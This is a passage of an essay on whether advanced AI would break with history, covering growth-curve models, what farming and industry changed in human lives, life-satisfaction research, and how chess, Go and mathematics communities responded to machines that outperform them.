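Two changes of mode are little evidence for a pattern. In the fitted model, growth became about 246 times as fast with farming and 144 times as fast with industry. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, writes in *A note on historical economic growth* that he sees no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, but he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. Hanson similarly argues that it would be foolish either to rely on the pattern or to ignore it.

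The ancient figures are a more serious problem. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, one widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC goes back to a single speculative paragraph in a book. Genetic evidence is no more reliable because, as a commenter on his post explained, it measures "effective population size", which can fall while the number of people rises, for instance when a growing tribe wipes out a distant one. A curve that closely fits these figures may mainly reflect how earlier scholars filled gaps in the data.

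Garfinkel mainly criticized a rival to Hanson's model, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993. In Kremer's model, growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger, because more people have more ideas, and there are no separate modes. Output then follows the growth law that Sandberg discusses for knowledge, with an exponent above 1, so it reaches infinity at a finite date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* interprets DeLong's series this way and finds that growth rates rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, so the same data can support either model.

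Garfinkel leans towards the view that growth has risen in steps. He notes that most prominent economic historians describe the industrial revolution as a break, and that it began in Britain rather than China, which had roughly 30 times as many people. If more people always meant faster progress, China should have industrialized first. His conclusion supports the view that a phase change has already happened, but his doubts about the data undermine any precise forecast of the next one.

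The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that three separate exponentials have more adjustable numbers than one smooth curve, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong. He accepted that the figures for the first 1,500 years AD are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up. But he thought discarding them should make people more uncertain, and should not favour separate modes.

Roodman tried to settle the matter with a model that keeps Kremer's accelerating growth but adds random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, that push output up or down at every moment. He fitted it to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019 and ran 10,000 simulated histories from the same starting point. The real figures stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In one of the twenty simulated histories he plotted, output exploded before 3000 BC, while in others it had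 not done so by AD 5000. When the simulations start from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

He then checked whether the industrial revolution could have been a chance fluctuation in a smooth acceleration. Using only data up to 1700, the model gave about a 5 per cent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations that started from the preceding date. Three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the past. The four most recent figures, from 1990 onwards, were all lower than the model would predict. These results from the best-known model of smooth acceleration are therefore evidence that the acceleration was not smooth, and they give some support to those who think the great surge is over.

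Roodman also makes an argument that doesn't depend on ancient data. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people invest enough to double all four, output rises fourfold, because there are twice as many resources and better technology gets twice as much out of each. With four times the output, people can invest four times as much, so each input grows from 2 units to 6. Output then rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. Growth accelerates as long as part of the output goes into better technology and inventions do not become too much harder to find.

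For most of history, higher output also led to more people. This stopped when richer families began to have fewer children, and world population growth has halved since its peak in 1968. Machines that did the work of people could restore the link between output and population. Roodman does not expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread and an economity can run out of natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up, his simulation produced a collapse instead of an explosion. He takes the infinities as a sign that the human path is unstable and could go sharply up or down.

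Someone who rejects the smooth curve can't be confident of steady growth either. Garfinkel grants that if the growth rate has jumped twice, a simple estimate would put the chance of another jump above 50 per cent. But that estimate doesn't show when the jump would happen or that AI would cause it.

### What a growth curve leaves out

World output is the market value of what people produce, so a bend in its curve shows a change in production, which is only one part of human life. Higher output also doesn't necessarily mean that people live better. Output grew nearly 200-fold during Hanson's farming era, but most of the increase fed a larger population, and the average farmer of 1700 lived about as poorly as the first farmers.

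The curve also depends on whose purchases are used to measure purchasing power. The historian Anton Howes, who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's post, mentions a calculation for English workers by the economist Gregory Clark. If the measure is what a medieval farm labourer bought, workers did not pass the best medieval standard until the nineteenth century. When the same wages are measured against what a middle-class American buys today, purchasing power had been improving steadily since about 1500.

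Howes adds that the size of an industry limits how much an invention in it can affect total output. A brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised total output, because most output came from farms. A cure for ageing would change a basic limit on human life more than anything in the industrial revolution did, but if it cost no more than aspirin, it too might have little effect on output, at least until people who would have retired or died went on working.

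The growth curve does not measure human standing. In Hanson's illustration of the next transition, growth is 6 per cent in 2040, 8 per cent in 2042, 50 per cent in 2044 and 500 per cent in 2046. Wages fall with the price of the machines that replace workers, so people who have only their labour to sell could starve, while those who own shares in the machine makers become very rich. Output would rise just as steeply if the owners shared their gains with everyone.

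## What farming and industry changed in people's lives, and what they did not

Figures for world output are a poor guide to how people lived, but there are better records, among them parish registers, diaries and skeletons. They can test a belief common among critics of the singularity, that technology keeps changing the world around people and leaves the human condition alone. Some rough figures:

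| | Before farming | Before or early in the industrial era | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 1 to 10 million (10,000 BC) | 0.8 to 1.1 billion (1800) | 8.3 billion (2026) |
| Children who die before 15 | about 50% | 40 to 50% (parts of Europe, about 1750) | 4% (2020) |
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 to 40 years | under 28 years (before 1800) | 73 years (2023) |
| People in extreme poverty | no comparable figure | 76 to 84% (1820) | about 10% (2025) |
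| Yearly hours of paid work (Britain, Germany, US) | no comparable figure | about 2,800 to 3,300 (1870) | about 1,400 to 1,800 (2017) |

### Numbers, deaths and poverty

Scholars' estimates collected by the U.S. Census Bureau put the world's population in 10,000 BC, about when farming began, at 1 million to 10 million. These are little more than guesses. IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) puts the present population at 8.3 billion, so even if the highest estimate is right, the population has grown more than 800-fold. It would have to grow only another 120-fold to reach a trillion, one of Bostrom's thresholds for a posthuman condition.

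For most of that time the population grew too slowly for anyone to notice. Growth averaged 0.04 per cent a year until 1700, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), and at that rate a population takes about 1,700 years to double. The fastest doubling on record, from 2.5 to 5 billion, took 37 years, from 1950 to 1987.

Some ten thousand years of farming apparently did little to keep children alive. Our World in Data's *Child and Infant Mortality* estimates that about half of all newborns died before they were 15 for most of human history. The evidence for prehistory is thin, but parish registers give similar figures for later farmers. *Testing the evolutionary basis of the predictive adaptive response hypothesis* reports that 42 per cent of people in four rural Finnish parishes between 1751 and 1877 died before 15, much as among present-day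 hunter-gatherers. The improvement came in the industrial era. Our World in Data estimates that the share dying before 15 was down to about a quarter in 1950 and 4 per cent in 2020. The improvement is still incomplete. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports 4.9 million deaths under the age of five in 2024, with progress more than 60 per cent slower since 2015 than before.

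Life expectancy mostly reflects the same change. Our World in Data's *Population Growth* puts the world average at under 28 years before 1800 and 73 in 2023.

The figures for poverty are more controversial. The economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson estimated in 2002 that 84 per cent of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820. Michalis Moatsos, who priced a basket of basic necessities instead of using a fixed income line, later put the share at 76 per cent. The World Bank's figure for 2025 is about 10 per cent. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel, in *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023), dispute that nearly everyone was destitute before industry. They argue from records of wages and people's heights that labourers in many regions could normally afford the basics, and that extreme poverty often spread when colonial rule disrupted the local economy. If they are right, the long-run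 fall in poverty was smaller than the table implies and, in some places, partly reversed an earlier rise.

### Hours of work

People's working hours probably rose over most of history. When the anthropologist Richard Lee recorded how the !Kung of the Kalahari spent their time in 1964, adults spent about 17 hours a week getting food and about 42 hours on all their work, including making tools and keeping house. In 2019, Mark Dyble and colleagues found that among the Agta of the Philippines, those who farmed worked about ten hours a week more than those who foraged. Both peoples have dealt with farmers for generations, so their hours are only a hint of how long people worked before farming.

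Industry at first made the working year longer still. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth studied court records in which witnesses mentioned what they were doing when a crime took place. He estimated that the English working year grew by a fifth or more between 1760 and 1830, largely because workers lost holidays and free Mondays. Hours later fell. Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that German workers averaged almost 3,300 hours in 1870, and by 2017 the average was below 1,400. Americans still worked about 1,750 hours that year, or about 34 a week excluding housework. That is more than twice the 15 hours a week that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast for 2030.

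### Industry compared with other events

Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) charts six measures of well-being from 1000 BC to AD 2000: life expectancy, income per head, the share of people above extreme poverty, energy use per person, military power (a proxy for technology in general) and the share of people living in democracies. All six turn sharply upward soon after 1800. Life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years over the previous 28 centuries, then rose by about 36 years. DeLong estimates that annual income per head, in 1990 prices, stayed between roughly $90 and $200 until 1800 and reached $6,539 by 2000.

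No other event in recorded history came close to having this effect. By Muehlhauser's estimates, the Black Death killed almost 10 per cent of the world's population, Genghis Khan's conquests nearly as many, and the Second World War about 3 per cent. As far as he can tell, none of them changed the curves for long. He considers the start of farming the closest rival to industry, but mostly leaves it out because it happened before anyone kept records.

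Some of the flatness before 1800 in Muehlhauser's chart comes from how he drew it. For life expectancy and poverty, he drew gently rising lines to represent what historians believe, and he set democracy at zero before 1800 because his main dataset begins there. He also used linear scales, on which a doubling of income from $100 to $200 is too small to see next to the later rise. These choices don't account for the 36 extra years of life, and the parish registers confirm that the change was real.

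The comparison's main weakness is its omissions. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run figures for happiness or relationships, gave up trying to estimate how many people were slaves, and left out leisure. His chart shows that industry, or something that happened at the same time, transformed people's circumstances. But its only measure of standing is democracy, and it measures none of the basic limits, except to the extent that life expectancy reflects them.

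### The health costs of early farming

Farming increased the number of people while apparently making many of them shorter and sicker. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses covering Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives the usual explanation, which is that early farmers ran a greater risk of famine, ate a narrower range of foods, and lived in permanent settlements where infections spread more easily. Illness or hunger in childhood can leave grooves in tooth enamel, and according to *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*, the frequency of such defects in the Nile Basin rose from about 40 to 70 per cent when farming arrived.

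Bones alone can't show whether farmers were short because they had been hungry or ill as children. Migrants brought farming to much of Europe, and they might have carried genes for shorter bodies. To separate the two explanations, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, collected measurements and ancient DNA from 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They predicted each person's height from genetic variants and compared the prediction with the skeleton.

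Marciniak and colleagues found that early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, after adjusting for the height their genes predicted. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time. Later Europeans gradually regained the lost height. The result supports the older studies, but not conclusively. The sample included only 23 hunter-gatherers, and the genetic scores accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in height. After a further correction for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres and could more easily have arisen by chance.

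*Altiplano agricultural origins was a process of economic resilience, not hardship* finds one exception near Lake Titicaca in the Andes, where people kept much the same diet for about four thousand years as they moved from foraging to farming.

A more basic difficulty is what archaeologists call the osteological paradox. As McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, a healthier population can leave sicker-looking remains. Disease takes time to mark bone, so people who die quickly leave skeletons with no sign of it, while people strong enough to survive for years may leave damaged ones. Some of the apparent harm from farming could come from weak children who would have died in earlier times but now survived to become short adults. This is less likely to explain all of the apparent harm if children kept dying at about the same rate as before.

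Farming could spread even if it made individual lives worse, because farmers had more children. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies while their population grew. It suggests that women had children closer together and that energy went into reproduction instead of bodily growth. A technology can therefore keep spreading for thousands of years without benefiting the average person who uses it.

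### Who ruled and who was needed

Before farming, most people lived in bands of 10 to 50. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* describes these bands as presumably quite equal, without steep hierarchies. This is an inference from graves, the remains of camps and comparisons with recent foragers. Farming let some people live permanently on the work of others. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that cereals were especially useful to rulers because they ripen above ground at a known time and keep well, so an official can measure the harvest and take a share. In the states that grew up on this basis, most people spent part of every year working for a landlord, a temple, a king or an owner.

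Farming didn't always lead to hierarchy. Çatalhöyük, in what is now Turkey, had thousands of inhabitants some nine thousand years ago, and archaeologists have found no palace there. The fishing peoples of the Pacific Northwest had nobles and slaves even though they didn't farm. But only farming supported empires with tens of millions of subjects. This may have been the largest change on record in the standing of ordinary people, and it was mostly for the worse.

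Industry changed their standing again, and in its early decades it made matters worse for many. British mills needed cotton, which planters in the American South grew with slave labour. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Slavery ended there because of a war and a constitutional amendment, not because machines had replaced slave labour. In Europe, former peasants and craftsmen came to depend on wages from employers who could dismiss them, but workers concentrated in factories and cities could also strike and organise. In Muehlhauser's data, less than 1 per cent of people lived in a democracy in 1800, and about half did by 2000. Industry didn't guarantee democracy, since the Soviet Union and China both industrialised under a single party.

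Through all these changes, those in charge were human and needed other humans. Past technology therefore profoundly changed people's standing relative to one another, while humanity as a whole kept its place and even improved it relative to other animals. An enslaved cotton picker had little reason to care about humanity's place, but superintelligence would threaten it, and the history of farming and industry contains no precedent for that threat.

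### What did not move

The fall in child deaths makes it easy to overestimate how much the limit on human lifespan has risen. In the Finnish parishes, people who reached 15 lived on average to about 57. If the 42 per cent who died before 15 lived two years on average, life expectancy at birth would have been about 34, although few adults died at that age.

Old age itself has changed a little. *The two halves of U-shaped mortality* gives Japanese figures for 1949 and 2009. The share of children who could expect to reach adulthood rose from 82.6 to 99.5 per cent. A woman who turned 100 had a 54 per cent chance of dying within a year in 1949 and a 27 per cent chance in 2009. Even if the risk stayed constant after 100, halving it would have added less than two years to her life expectancy. Because the risk keeps rising with age, the real gain was smaller. No one on record has lived longer than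 Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122.

The other basic limits changed even less. Farming altered some people's bodies. About a third of adults can now digest milk, an ability that spread among people who kept cattle. But everyone still has only one body. Writing and the telephone carry people's words to others, but no one can feel another person's pain. People depend on each other as much as ever, though a Londoner now relies on thousands of strangers for breakfast, where a forager relied on a few dozen companions she had known all her life.

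### Contentment without much money

Better circumstances might not have made people more content, and some surveys seem to support this. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries. They included Tuareg in Algeria, Tibetans in China, Mapuche in Chile and Tsimane' in the Bolivian Amazon, all of whom live largely from farming, fishing, herding or gathering. Only 64 per cent of households had received any cash during the study. The researchers estimated incomes from the market price of possessions such as cooking pots, shotguns and motorbikes, and at most sites these estimates were below $1,000 per person a year.

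Interviewers asked people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.8. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 in the western highlands of Guatemala, and four sites averaged above 8. In the Gallup World Poll, by contrast, no country with output below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7.

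Part of the contrast comes from how the questions are worded. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder whose top step is "the best possible life for you", which usually produces lower scores than asking about satisfaction, by one point in recent surveys of the same countries. Subtracting a point from the Guatemalan score would still leave it level with some of the world's richest countries.

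Richer households at the 19 sites tended to report slightly higher satisfaction. But wealth explained only about 5 per cent of the differences between individuals, while wealth and village together explained 35 per cent. Galbraith and colleagues suggest that trust, family, nature and religion may matter more than wealth, though the survey did not test these explanations. Another study, *Happy without money*, found the highest satisfaction where people used money least. However, *Happy just because* found that three Indigenous societies scored only slightly above the middle of the scale, and warned that scores may not mean the same thing in different cultures.

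These surveys are good evidence that people don't need high incomes to be satisfied, but much weaker evidence about life before industry. The people surveyed live in the twenty-first century, and many own mobile phones. Nobody has asked parents in a society where half of all children die to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The researchers also chose the sites for a study of climate change and excluded villages with unusual circumstances.

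### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans in general were not clearly happier in 1970 than in 1946, although average income had grown by well over half. One explanation is that people judge their income against their neighbours', so they feel better off when they start to earn more than their neighbours, but not when everyone's income doubles. Another is hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to an improvement and their feelings move back towards where they were.

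Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). With data from many more countries, they found that each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction, and that the relation is similar within countries, between countries and over time. They also re-examined Japan, where satisfaction had seemed flat through the post-war boom. The Japanese survey's questions had changed several times, and between the changes satisfaction had mostly risen. Stevenson and Wolfers conceded that the United States remained an exception.

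Easterlin and four colleagues replied in 2010 that their critics had mixed up booms and slumps with long-term growth. Happiness rises and falls with the economy from year to year, they wrote, but over ten years or more it doesn't rise faster in countries that grow faster. They pointed to China, South Korea and Chile, where incomes had doubled in less than twenty years with no clear gain in happiness.

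Neither side's surveys go back further than the 1940s, and projecting their results onto earlier centuries gives a strange answer. Comparisons between countries suggest that each doubling of income adds roughly half a point to life satisfaction. On DeLong's figures, income per head doubled about five times between 1800 and 2000, so the average person in 1800 would have been about two and a half points less satisfied than people are now. Today's world average is about 5.5, which would put the average in 1800 at about 3. Yet Galbraith and colleagues found no site below 5.1. Either the relationship between income and satisfaction doesn't apply to the past, or life in 1800 was much worse than life in a poor village today for reasons that income alone doesn't capture.

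People also adapt less completely to changes in their lives than the best-known study of adaptation suggests. In 1978 Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 of their neighbours and found the winners hardly any happier. But a 2020 Swedish study of thousands of lottery players found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade. Brickman's study also included 29 people paralysed in accidents, who were clearly less happy than the neighbours, though people who cite the study often forget this.

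### A moving standard

Even perfectly flat satisfaction scores would not show that life had stayed the same. Let Q be how well someone's life is going and S the standard by which she judges it. A simple model of her answer is

score = 5 + k(Q − S)

where k says how strongly the answer responds to the difference. If Q and S rise by the same amount, the score doesn't change at all. Someone who looked only at scores could not tell this from a world where neither had moved. In fact Gallup's question makes a moving standard almost inevitable, because the best life possible for a person in 1750 was not the best life possible now. The scale also ends at 10, whereas income and lifespan have no such ceiling.

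The death of a child is a good test because it is hard to dismiss as a matter of fashion or comfort. Our World in Data's *How often did parents see their children die?* reports that married women in an eighteenth-century Bavarian village had 5.6 children on average and lost 2.8 of them before the age of 15. In nineteenth-century Sweden, a woman lost about one child under five on average, and today the figure is 0.006. Suppose the Bavarian mother and a Swedish mother today both rated their satisfaction with life at 7. The Bavarian might mean that her life had gone well compared with her sister's, who had buried four children, so it would be absurd to conclude from the matching scores that the deaths made no difference.

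The diaries that Our World in Data quotes suggest that parents did not get used to losing children. John Evelyn wrote "Here ends the joy of my life" when his five-year-old son died in 1658. He lost seven of his eight children in all. William Brownlow, who lost 13 of 19, wrote after his fifteenth child died that God had "broken me asunder and shaken me to pieces". These men were rich and literate, and some parents may have felt differently. In *Death Without Weeping* (1992), the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes described mothers in a Brazilian shantytown who showed little grief for sickly babies they had never expected to live. But if these women had learned from poverty not to love a child too soon, the deaths had still changed their lives.

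Modern parents don't fully recover either. Catherine Rogers and colleagues compared 428 bereaved American parents with similar parents who had not lost a child. The bereaved parents were still more depressed and in worse health an average of 18 years after the death. So the fall in child deaths probably spared people an enormous amount of suffering, whether or not average satisfaction rose.

Evelyn's diary also contains the best evidence for what did not change. Parents lose children less often now, but a reader today still understands his grief immediately, although almost everything else about his household would need explaining.

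### How much constancy survives

Past technology changed people's circumstances and the standing of most individuals. It left the basic limits on human life in place, with a small exception for extreme old age, and it probably left the main human emotions unchanged. The claim that there was "no phase change" is therefore defensible only if it means that people still age, die, live in one body and think alone, and that other people still rule and employ them.

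This kind of constancy is a weak basis for predicting the future. Ploughs and steam engines did not affect the processes that cause ageing, so their history can't show what would happen if some technology did. Nor can it show what would happen to people's standing if machines could operate without them. The record does give a reason to distrust people's ratings of their own lives as a sign that all is well. If people who lived for a thousand years, or under the rule of machines, rated their lives at 7 out of 10, we could infer almost nothing from the score about how their lives had changed.

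Researchers could measure how people's standards change by asking people in many societies, every ten years, to rate the same short description of a life, such as that of a healthy farmer who has enough to eat and has lost two of her five children. If the ratings fell as child deaths became rarer, people's standards would have risen, and the researchers could correct the satisfaction scores for this. Surveys like the one at the 19 sites could also record how many children each person had lost, and ask about feelings several times a day instead of asking once about life as a whole.

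DNA and bones from many more hunter-gatherers, and the skeletons of children, would be the most useful evidence about early farming. They would help show whether farming made people sicker or kept sick people alive. No future survey can measure how satisfied people were in 1750 or in 10,000 BC.

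## What happens to people where machines already outdo them

Three groups of people have already seen machines outdo them at thinking, an experience that the history of ploughs and steam engines doesn't cover. Chess players lost their lead over computers around the turn of the century, Go players lost theirs in 2016, and research mathematicians began to lose theirs in 2026. Their responses offer a first, small test of the crisis of meaning that Cowen and Balwit predict.

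### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. Matches between people and machines stayed fairly close for a few years. Then in 2006 Deep Fritz, a program anyone could buy, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4 to 2, and champions stopped playing serious matches against the best programs.

Chess ratings give an idea of the gap today. A player rated D points below an opponent should score, on average,

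1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's in 2014, was 2882, and the best programs have ratings of around 3600. If the two scales matched, which they do only roughly, Carlsen at his best could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games.

People kept playing chess after machines surpassed them. The rating list of FIDE, the international federation, grew from tens of thousands of players in the late 1990s to several hundred thousand in the 2020s. Some of this growth occurred because FIDE cut the minimum rating from 2000 to 1000 over the same period, which let in many weaker players. But there was real growth too, and India went from one grandmaster in 1988 to more than 80 by 2024. The website Chess.com passed 100 million accounts in December 2022, though the pandemic and the television drama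 *The Queen's Gambit* contributed a lot to that increase, and many of the accounts are idle.

Chess programs probably helped. A talented child in Chennai used to need a strong coach or a move to Moscow, but can now get better analysis from a program on a cheap phone than from any coach.

The prize fund for the world chess championship fell from $3 million in 1990, when Kasparov played Anatoly Karpov, to $2.5 million in 2024, when a dollar was worth less than half as much. The end of the Cold War may explain the drop better than computers do, since sponsors in 1990 were paying for a famous Soviet rivalry.

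Computers changed how professionals play chess. Players memorise long sequences of opening moves that a program has checked, and in 2018 Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve slow games of their title match. Computers also made cheating easy. According to the French federation, during the 2010 Chess Olympiad an accomplice at home ran a French player's game through a program and texted the moves to the team's captain, who signalled them to the player by standing behind particular tables. Organisers now ban phones and scan players for hidden devices.

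Chess survived in large part because tournaments ban machines. The machines are stronger, but spectators want to see what two people can do. Few other activities can exclude machines this way. A hospital, for example, would be sued if it banned the best available diagnosis to keep its doctors interested.

### Lee Sedol and the Go players who stayed

Lee Sedol of South Korea had won 18 international Go titles when he lost four games to one to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he worked frantically and became the best player in the world, he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game.

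He also left because of a long dispute with the Korean players' association, which he had quit in 2016, but AI was the reason he stressed. He had lost the possibility of being the best, though AlphaGo took no job or title from him and had no power over him. For him, that loss was enough to spoil an activity to which he had given his life since childhood.

Most of his colleagues carried on, and they got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023), Minkyu Shin and three co-authors analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen, a comparison that required about 58 billion simulated game patterns. If the program's move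 left a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move left 49, the player had lost three percentage points.

The quality of play had hardly changed for decades, but it rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared. Shin and colleagues also looked for novel moves, those that made a game differ from every earlier one on record. These became more common and better, whereas in earlier decades novelty had brought little advantage.

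Some players copied the machines, but the essayist Henrik Karlsson, who wrote about the study, reports that moves they could have memorised from a program account for only about 40 per cent of the improvement. The rest came from moves the program would not have chosen. He also points out that play improved most once players could get free programs that showed their analysis, more than a year after Lee's defeat. Players evidently learned much more from exploring a program's analysis at home than from seeing AlphaGo win.

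The study used a program to rate the players' moves, so "better" means better by the program's standards. Since such programs beat every human, their ratings are probably the best available. A more serious limit is that Shin and colleagues measured the players' moves but not their motivation, and a professional might play better than ever and love the game less. Counts of active players have a similar weakness, because they leave out people who quit, as Lee did, and people who might have taken up Go if AlphaGo had never existed.

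### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a better guide than Go to what might happen in other kinds of work, because engineers and physicists use theorems, while nobody outside the game depends on the result of a Go match. But mathematicians have had much less time to adjust than Go players.

In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no one interviewed for it thought AI would replace mathematicians. Terence Tao, one of the most admired mathematicians, looked forward to working on thousands of problems at once instead of one. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's geometry conjecture. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

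The Kakeya conjecture concerns how much space one needs to point a needle in every direction. In July, Hong Wang received a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, largely for settling the standard three-dimensional version with Joshua Zahl. Less than three months later, OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof that covers four dimensions, according to *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

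Three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted on his blog. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but object that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal. Mathematicians have always treated it as a sign of a new idea, because a person who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found one. Others then discussed the idea, simplified it and taught it, until an undergraduate could learn it from a textbook. If a machine produces the answer and the company moves on to the next problem, people learn that a statement is true, but perhaps without understanding anything new.

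The medallists also worry about students. Supervisors often choose a problem because working on it will teach a student the right skills. The problem no longer serves that purpose if a machine can finish it overnight. The medallists think other professions will face the same difficulty, since years of training have taught people to ask new questions as well as deliver results.

Tao himself changed his mind quickly. Howlett writes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before. Two days before the declaration, Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog a warning from Tao that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to stop telling one another about promising ideas. They have needed each other's half-finished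 work for centuries, and this mutual dependence, which is part of what standing means, is being weakened by machines that have no power over anyone.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reported that the complaint drew more than 7,000 signatures within a week. It also included an objection by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the complaint "will not age well". He agrees that understanding is what matters, but argues that people's idea of understanding has changed before. For instance, mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although the proof runs to thousands of pages and no individual can absorb all of it. He expects groups of people to interpret machines' proofs in the same way.

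This is possible, but the people who classified the groups learned a great deal by doing it, and each part of the proof had an author who understood it. When a machine produces a proof, nobody has that understanding at first. Someone has to decide that studying a result already known to be true is worth months of their life. The medallists also write that ideas from AI need "willing mathematicians" to develop them.

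Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees that the companies don't aim at understanding, but objects that mathematicians don't either. He says they have not treated students or ideas with the care the declaration describes. If he is right, AI has made an old failing worse, and the period the medallists want to protect was not as good as they remember.

### How mathematicians' work has changed

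Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Only 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed some use, according to *Quanta*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

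Some of the rise in disclosed use must come from people admitting to AI use they had not previously reported, especially after the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, drew attention to the subject. Even so, few professions have ever taken up a tool this quickly, which counts against the view that every institution needs decades to adopt one.

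The counts also don't measure how the authors feel. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes going through a week of new papers in his own two subfields. He wanted to know how many colleagues used AI, but he also planned to write to some of them in the hope of "a true human contact".

Individual mathematicians have reacted to AI very differently. Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, told the organisers of the Leiden Declaration that he thinks about his ideas without AI and mostly avoids reading text it has written, according to The Next Web. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, as welcoming AI as an honest research assistant but calling most of what is happening "a total mess". Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, argued in October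 that there had never been a better time to become a mathematician.

An episode at the California Institute of Technology shows people adapting. In August a group of students planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would spend 40 hours attacking open problems with AI. Anthropic agreed to give a million dollars' worth of computing, and OpenAI promised to match it. About 2,000 people signed a letter of protest, and about as many applied to compete or judge. Tao and a Caltech professor got the two sides talking, both companies withdrew, and the students redesigned the event. According to *Quanta*'s column, teams would now look for better proofs of old results, including one whose proof fills more than 250 pages, and some would then spend two months writing up their work with mentors.

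The students had found a task that is valuable because it helps people understand something, so a machine can help without making the task pointless. Bostrom would call this only partly an artificial goal, since a clear proof is useful to everyone who reads it later. The task also depends on a sponsor who cares whether people understand the result.

The dispute over authorship is about who benefits. *Quanta* reports that the Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Having their name on a paper helps people get jobs and lets readers know who is responsible for mistakes. A model doesn't need a job, and it can't resign or be ashamed. A company can answer for mistakes, but if companies get the credit for the main results, a young mathematician will find it harder to show a hiring committee what she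 can do.

### What these cases can test

The chess player who lost to Deep Fritz kept his home and his right to vote. The match gave neither him nor the program authority over anyone, because people play games for their own sake and the winner gets nothing beyond the win. We can therefore use games to study how being surpassed affects people on its own, but not what happens when the stronger player is also in charge.

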